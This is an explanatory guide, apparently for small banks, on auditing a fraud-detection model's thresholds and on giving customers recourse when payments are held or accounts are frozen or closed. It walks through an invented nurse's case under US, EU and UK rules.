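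The monthly check of the 50 payments just below the threshold is more useful, provided the bank decides in advance what result would make it lower the threshold. After six months, the bank will have checked 300 payments. If three were fraudulent, the true share could be from 0.3% to 2.9%. That range is too wide to decide whether reviewing these payments is worth the cost, so the bank should keep sampling. If ten were fraudulent, the range is 1.8% to 6%, and the bank should lower the threshold for payments of around $2,000.

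U.S. Bank used this method on its money-laundering alerts and then ignored the results. It had capped the number of alerts to match its staffing. In November 2011, its staff found that half of the transactions they sampled just below the cut-off over the past year had led to suspicious activity reports. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, puts the share at regularly over 25% and as high as 80%. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012. Its parent company later accepted responsibility and agreed to pay $528 million.

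A small bank shouldn't expect to find fraud at anything like those rates, because the caps at U.S. Bank were tight and a transaction can be suspicious enough to report without being proven criminal. But the case shows the danger of setting money-laundering thresholds to suit the number of staff. A bank can weigh the cost of review against fraud losses that it would bear itself, but that comparison doesn't excuse it from a legal duty to report.

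Sampling near the threshold will not find frauds that looked entirely ordinary to the model, such as a scam in which the customer uses her own phone. For those, the bank has to trace every loss that a customer reports. Someone looks up the score at the time, the model version, the data that the model received, and any worry that a teller had noted. A quarter's 15 missed frauds might divide like this:

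| What the trace shows | Frauds | What the bank does next |
|---|---|---|
| Scored just below the threshold | 4 | Considers them alongside the monthly sample |
| Scored low although the data were complete | 6 | Sends the cases to the vendor and adds the method to the reviewers' list of blind spots |
| Scored low because data about the phone were missing | 3 | Asks the online-banking company when the data stopped arriving |
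| Never scored | 2 | Finds out which payments bypass the model |

A lower threshold would help only with the first group. For the five frauds in the last two groups, the bank needs to repair its data connections, and a better model would make no difference until then.

Tracing five losses a month takes about two and a half hours, at half an hour each. Reviewing the sample below the threshold takes ten hours, the seeded cases take two, and the figures and complaints take another two. At $45 an hour, the check costs about $740 a month, so it pays for itself if it prevents one average fraud every two months. If the bank can't spare 16 hours, it should halve the sample below the threshold before it gives up tracing losses, because every loss it traces is a fraud the system is known to have missed.

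## Correcting a wrong flag for the customer

Tracing reported losses helps the victims of frauds the system missed, but far more customers have honest payments wrongly flagged. The invented bank's system flagged 4,620 honest payments last year. Most of those customers needed only a phone call, but one wrong flag can lead to another.

Suppose a nurse is moving to a new apartment. On Friday evening she uses a new phone to send $1,400 to a landlord she has never paid, and the system holds the payment. The reviewer calls on Saturday morning, but the nurse is on shift. At noon the hold expires, and the bank cancels the payment and returns the money to her balance. She sends it again that evening, and the system holds it again.

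On Monday a customer receives $400 from each of three colleagues for a shared holiday and deposits an $8,000 check from her insurer. A reviewer sees a new phone, several incoming payments and two attempts to send money out, suspects the account belongs to a money mule, and freezes it. On Thursday two managers decide to close the account.

### The held payment

US federal law gives the nurse few rights on Friday night. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, requires a bank to investigate when a consumer reports an error in an electronic payment. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) lists unauthorised transfers, wrong amounts and bookkeeping mistakes among the errors. A payment the bank held on purpose doesn't clearly fit any of these. Merely asking whether a payment went through doesn't start the procedure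 either, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*. If the bank had cancelled the payment but not returned the $1,400 to her balance, she could report a bookkeeping error, and the regulation's deadlines would apply.

The Act also makes a bank liable, subject to the terms of the account, for damage it causes by failing to send a payment on time. The account agreement should therefore say that the bank may hold suspicious payments and for how long.

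A single reviewer can release the $1,400. The avoidable mistake happened on Saturday, when nobody recorded that the first hold had expired only because the nurse was at work, so her second attempt looked to the next reviewer like a thief trying again.

### The deposited check

Federal limits on holding deposits are much stricter. Regulation CC sets the dates by which a bank must let customers withdraw deposited money, and the eCFR's *§ 229.13 Exceptions* lists the grounds for holding a check longer. For example, a bank can delay the part of a day's check deposits above $6,725, which is $1,275 of the nurse's $8,000. That threshold took effect in July 2025 and will apply for five years, according to the CFPB's *Availability of Funds and Collection of Checks (Regulation CC) Threshold Adjustments* (2024).

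The bank can delay the rest only if it has reasonable cause to believe that the insurer's bank won't pay the check. The rule requires facts that would convince a reasonable person, and the bank can't rely on the type of check or the class of person who deposits it. A high fraud score is probably not enough by itself, but a call in which the insurer says it never issued the check would be enough.

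The bank must give the nurse a written notice with the amount, the reason and the date when she can withdraw the money. If it learns the facts only after the deposit, it has until the next business day to send the notice. The bank can normally delay an ordinary check by up to five extra business days, and if it takes longer, it has to show that the delay was reasonable. The bank must also keep a short record of the facts behind its doubt.

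These exceptions don't cover cash or electronic deposits. To keep the nurse from withdrawing her colleagues' $1,200, the bank needs another legal ground and should ask its lawyer which one applies.

### The frozen account

No general federal rule sets a deadline for lifting a freeze that a bank imposes on suspicion of fraud. The account agreement, state law and the federal ban on unfair practices, which the CFPB relied on against Bank of America, all limit what the bank may do, but none of them sets a time by which the customer must regain access to her money.

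When the customer phones, the call staff say only that her account is "under review" because they are afraid of revealing a suspicious activity report. The secrecy rule doesn't require them to be so vague. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), which four federal regulators joined in September, confirms that staff can discuss the underlying transactions, including their dates, amounts and parties. They can also ask what a payment is for and where money came from, warn a customer about money mule schemes, and tell her that a restriction may be related to suspected fraud. They still can't reveal that a report exists, but sharing the facts doesn't in itself break the secrecy rule, even if a customer who knows the rules could guess from them that the bank filed one.

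Staff should also avoid hinting at an investigation. National Law Review's *New Guidance Addresses SAR Confidentiality and Customer Communications* warns that employees can expose the bank to penalties by implying that the police are involved or even that an internal investigation is under way. The phrase "under review" comes closer to such a hint than a plain question about the three payments of $400, which the nurse could have answered in a minute.

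During the call, she also reports a $300 debit card purchase in a shop she has never visited. Regulation E clearly covers this purchase, and the freeze doesn't suspend that coverage.

| What the bank must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Start investigating | Promptly, without waiting for a police report or a written statement |
| Finish | 10 business days after her call (20 if the payment came within 30 days of the account's first deposit) |
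| Finish, if it needs longer | 45 calendar days, or 90 for a card purchase in a shop, a payment started abroad or a new account |
| Credit her account in the meantime, if it takes longer | Within the first 10 or 20 business days |
| Tell her about the credit | Two business days after making it |
| Correct an error | One business day after finding it |
| Report the result | Three business days after finishing |

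She has 60 days from the statement that first shows the purchase to report it, and she can do so by phone. The provisional credit must include any interest. It must be at least $250, because the bank may withhold up to $50 if it reasonably believes the purchase was unauthorised. The bank must also give her full use of the money, which is hard to do if it pays the money into a frozen account, so the invented bank would give it to her in cash at a branch.

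The bank has the burden of proving that the nurse authorised the purchase. A low fraud score doesn't prove that, so the bank also has to check its own records, such as where the shop is and where she normally spends money. If it rejects the claim, it must explain its findings in writing and offer her the documents it relied on. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, examiners have found banks that paid the provisional credit late, left out the interest or never paid it. Benton suggests rechecking a sample of rejected claims, which would also show whether staff are letting the score decide. (Regulation E protects consumers, so a shopkeeper with a business account can't rely on any of these deadlines.)

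### The closure

In a version of *The bank closed my checking account and did not notify me* last reviewed in 2021, the OCC told customers that banks may generally close accounts for any reason and without notice. By July 2026, the OCC had changed this to say that closing an account without notice "may be lawful" in certain circumstances, including fraud. The new wording is more cautious, but it doesn't give the nurse a right to keep her account.

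Most recent federal action on closures concerns "debanking", the refusal of service because of a customer's beliefs or lawful business. An executive order of August 2025 made preventing it a priority. In April 2026 the OCC and the FDIC barred themselves from pressing banks to close accounts because of a customer's views or reputation risk, meaning harm to a bank's public image unrelated to its finances or operations. The rule applies to community banks, according to the OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), and the NCUA adopted a similar one in June. These rules don't oblige a bank to take or keep any particular business, as Goodwin's *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk* (2026) points out.

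On October 14, 2026, the OCC accused the largest US banks of discriminating against customers and lawful businesses (Norman-Diamond and Mizell, 2026, *US regulator accuses nation's largest banks of debanking customers over political views*). The CFPB announced investigations the same day, which cover large institutions and create no new legal requirements (Legal 500, 2026, *CFPB Announces New Initiative Targeting Debanking Practices At Large Financial Institutions*). A small bank that closes an account over suspected fraud is not the target, but it should record the facts behind each closure in case a customer alleges another motive.

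The nurse can ask for a reason, and the joint statement lets the bank give one. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, argues that regulators should require banks to do so. The nurse's case supports that view, because nobody at the bank knows about the holiday and she can't correct a suspicion she hasn't been told about. Explanations would also tell real mules what gave them away, but the bank can name the three payments, which a mule already knows about, without describing its thresholds.

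The customer can also complain to the bank's supervisor or to the CFPB. The CFPB's *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans and Fighting Debanking* states that the bureau will forward complaints to the company, which generally responds within 15 days. A complaint may persuade the bank to review the case again, but only the bank can decide to keep the account open.

### When the closure follows her

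Suppose the bank reports the closure to an agency that collects records of mishandled accounts, and a credit union then refuses to open an account for her, partly because of the agency's consumer report. The U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports* obliges the credit union to notify her. The notice must name the agency and explain that she has 60 days to get a free copy of the report and can dispute its contents, according to the text on BankersOnline. If she disputes the entry, the bank must investigate and correct anything inaccurate.

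It is less clear whether data inside a fraud product count as a consumer report. A warning that several banks share through a vendor might count if a bank uses it to refuse an account, but is less likely to if the bank uses it only to hold one payment. A bank should ask its vendor in writing whether any of the data come from a consumer reporting agency.

Credit law requires a bank to give specific reasons only for credit decisions. An ordinary checking account isn't credit, but if the nurse also had a $500 overdraft line, closing that line would normally be an "adverse action" under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The bank would have 30 days to give her its main reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, "you did not reach our required score" is not a sufficient reason. Declining a single credit card purchase in a shop usually doesn't require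 a notice. The CFPB's amended Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026, according to NASCUS's *CFPB Rule Summaries*, but the changes mainly concern discrimination.

### If she lived in the European Union or the United Kingdom

EU data-protection law gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has the right to give her side, contest the result and have a human intervene. Under the law's preamble, national or EU law may authorise such decisions for fraud monitoring.

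A reviewer froze the nurse's account, so the right would apply only if that reviewer had merely confirmed the system's recommendation. An automatic freeze that stopped her rent payment would probably qualify. A two-hour hold probably wouldn't, but the EU Court of Justice hasn't ruled on one. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the court held that calculating a credit score can itself count as the decision if another company relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor's fraud score, though that is untested.

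In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to learn, in understandable terms, which of her data the assessment used and how they led to the result. A formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result could help. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

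Fraud vendors are most reluctant to release this kind of counterfactual explanation. The ruling concerned credit, and EU countries can restrict access to protect criminal investigations, so it is unclear how much a bank must reveal about a fraud flag. From July 2027, an EU regulation on money laundering will also require meaningful human intervention when a bank uses an automated process to refuse or end a customer relationship on those grounds. The customer will be able to get an explanation and challenge the decision, but the bank won't have to disclose a suspicious activity report.

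The United Kingdom has loosened its version of the EU right. Since early 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let companies fully automate most decisions with serious effects, as long as they tell the person, let her respond and offer a human review. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

| UK or EU rule | Does it reach the nurse's case? |
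|---|---|
| EU and UK rights on automated decisions | Probably, for an automatic freeze. Uncertain for a short hold. Not if a reviewer really decides |
| EU right to an explanation | Where the EU right on automated decisions applies, but the extent is uncertain for fraud |
| UK rule on delaying payments | Yes. The bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone else, must normally tell her why by the end of the next business day, and pays any interest or charges that the delay causes her |
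| UK rule on closing accounts | Only if she opened the account recently and the bank doesn't suspect serious crime |

UK banks must give 90 days' notice and a written reason before closing an account, but only if the account is open-ended and was opened since April 28, 2026, as LondonLovesBusiness' *Why small firms can still lose their bank accounts* explains. If the nurse's account were ten years old, two months' notice without a reason could be enough. A bank that suspects serious crime can close even a new account without notice, and that exception covers many closures that result from fraud flags.

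### A recourse process for a small bank

The law leaves most of the nurse's problem to the bank's own procedures. The invented bank sets these terms for itself:

| | Held payment | Frozen account | Planned closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reverse it | The reviewer on duty, with a second person above $5,000 | The reviewer who did not impose the freeze, or the fraud officer | The chief financial officer, who took no part in the decision |
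| When the customer gets an answer | Within two hours, or by noon the next day | By the end of the next day | Within five business days of her appeal |
| What she can use in the meantime | The rest of her balance | Money that isn't in question | The same, and the bank postpones the closure |

All three routes start with a call to the number on the back of the customer's card, because a thief can put any number in a text message. Whoever answers can either release the money or transfer the call to someone who can, so a customer like the nurse isn't delayed further by someone who can only apologize.

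During a freeze, customers most need access to money for essentials. The nurse had $2,300 in her account before her colleagues' $1,200 arrived, so the bank could restrict the $1,200 and let her spend the rest by card. If staff fear that a thief controls her login, they can check her identity and give her up to $500 in cash at a branch, or pay her landlord directly once they have confirmed who he is. The bank can't release money frozen by a court order or sanctions law, and it shouldn't pay out funds that may belong to a fraud victim.

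The first message should tell her what happened, where the money is and what to do next:

> We have paused your $1,400 payment to Parkside Rentals because you sent it from a phone we have not seen before. The money is still in your account. To send it, call the number on the back of your card before noon on Saturday. We will never ask for your password or a code.

The bank also has to stop the same flag from returning. When the nurse explains the move and the holiday, the reviewer records the new phone and the landlord as checked, sends the vendor a corrected label of "honest", and removes her from any internal list of suspected mules. If the bank has already reported the closure to an outside agency, it withdraws the report. The vendor then rescores the $1,400 payment. If the score is still above the threshold, the bank adds an exemption for ordinary payments to this landlord from this phone,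 and keeps every other check on the account. The bank also refunds any fees and offers her a letter for the landlord explaining that the bank caused the delay.

### Would easy release help thieves?

A thief can also phone to get a frozen account released. He may have the customer's password and birth date, and he will sound just as upset about being unable to pay the rent. This objection is serious because wrongly releasing an account costs far more than wrongly freezing one.

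Suppose 30 people a year appeal against a freeze at the invented bank, 20 of them honest customers and ten of them thieves. Using the earlier figures of $300 for a wrong freeze and $7,000 for an account takeover, refusing everyone would cost $6,000, and releasing everyone would cost $70,000. Now suppose staff spend half an hour on each appeal, which costs $675 a year, and wrongly refuse one honest customer, which costs $300. That is better than refusing everyone only if they release fewer than about 7% of the thieves, because

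(6,000 − 675 − 300) / 70,000 = 0.072.

The bank can't confirm from its own results that it meets this standard. Even if staff turned away all ten thieves in a year, the true share of thieves they would let through could be as high as 26%. So the process shouldn't depend entirely on how well a reviewer judges a voice.

Restoring access in stages limits how much a thief can take. The bank first restores card payments up to a daily limit and transfers to payees the customer used before the suspicious activity began. Payments to new payees stay blocked until she visits a branch or answers a call to a number that was on file before that activity. If the first stage limits the possible loss to $500 per account, giving all ten thieves that level of access would cost at most $5,000, which is less than the cost of refusing everyone. The block on new payees has to stay in place even after the bank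 cancels a held payment, because the thief could otherwise send the payment again.

The $300 figure is also only a guess at the harm to the customer, whose money is at stake. A nurse who loses an apartment because of a wrong flag would put it much higher. This strengthens the case for giving the customer a quick hearing, but not for lowering the standard of evidence.

### Checking whether errors fall on the same people

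Even with a fair appeal process, one group of customers can end up appealing far more often than the rest. Berry (2026) reports in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* that more than 20,000 consumers abruptly lost their accounts in the months before June 2026, and that experts linked the closures to federal immigration policy. Berry does not blame fraud models, but a bank that examines only its model's scores could miss a similar pattern in its staff's decisions.

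US regulators now do less to look for error rates that differ between groups of customers. The CFPB no longer uses disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended it. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the rule that brought this change into Regulation B, so the law on credit may change again. Customers can still sue over intentional race discrimination, and some states have stricter laws. A small bank also has a business reason to check for uneven error rates, since they usually mean the system is misclassifying some ordinary behaviour.

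Banks generally don't record race for checking accounts, but the invented bank knows each customer's age, branch, account type and chosen language. Suppose 10% of its customers use the app in Spanish and send 10% of its payments. Of the 20 accounts the bank wrongly froze last year, six belonged to these customers, when an even spread would give two. Six or more would occur by chance about 1% of the time. If the number had been four, chance would be a reasonable explanation, because four or more would occur 13% of the time. The bank should choose which groups to check before it looks at the results. If it checks ten groups, at least one will seem as uneven as the six freezes in about one year in ten, even if nothing is wrong.

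A result consistent with chance is weak evidence of fairness. Even if Spanish-speaking customers were twice as likely as others to suffer a wrong freeze, a year's 20 cases would look consistent with chance about 70% of the time. The bank can combine cases from several years, but it will learn faster from held payments, which are far more common and less harmful.

Suppose 720 of last year's 4,800 alerts concerned these customers, and nine of the 720 were fraud. At the bank's average rate of 3.75%, 27 would have been fraud. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the system is flagging this group on weaker evidence. The bank should also count each customer once, in case a few people with many alerts account for the difference.

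Next, someone sorts the 720 alerts by reason code. If most of the extra ones come from regular payments to relatives abroad, the vendor can compare each payment with that customer's history, and the bank can backtest the change to see how much fraud it would miss. The vendor can also rescore 20 of the payments with only the language setting changed. If the scores change, the model is using the language itself; otherwise, it may still be using something associated with language, such as the neighbourhood or the payee's country. The fraud officer should read the full records of all six wrongly frozen accounts, which takes about three hours. They may show that a reviewer couldn't understand the customer on the phone, which changing the model wouldn't fix.
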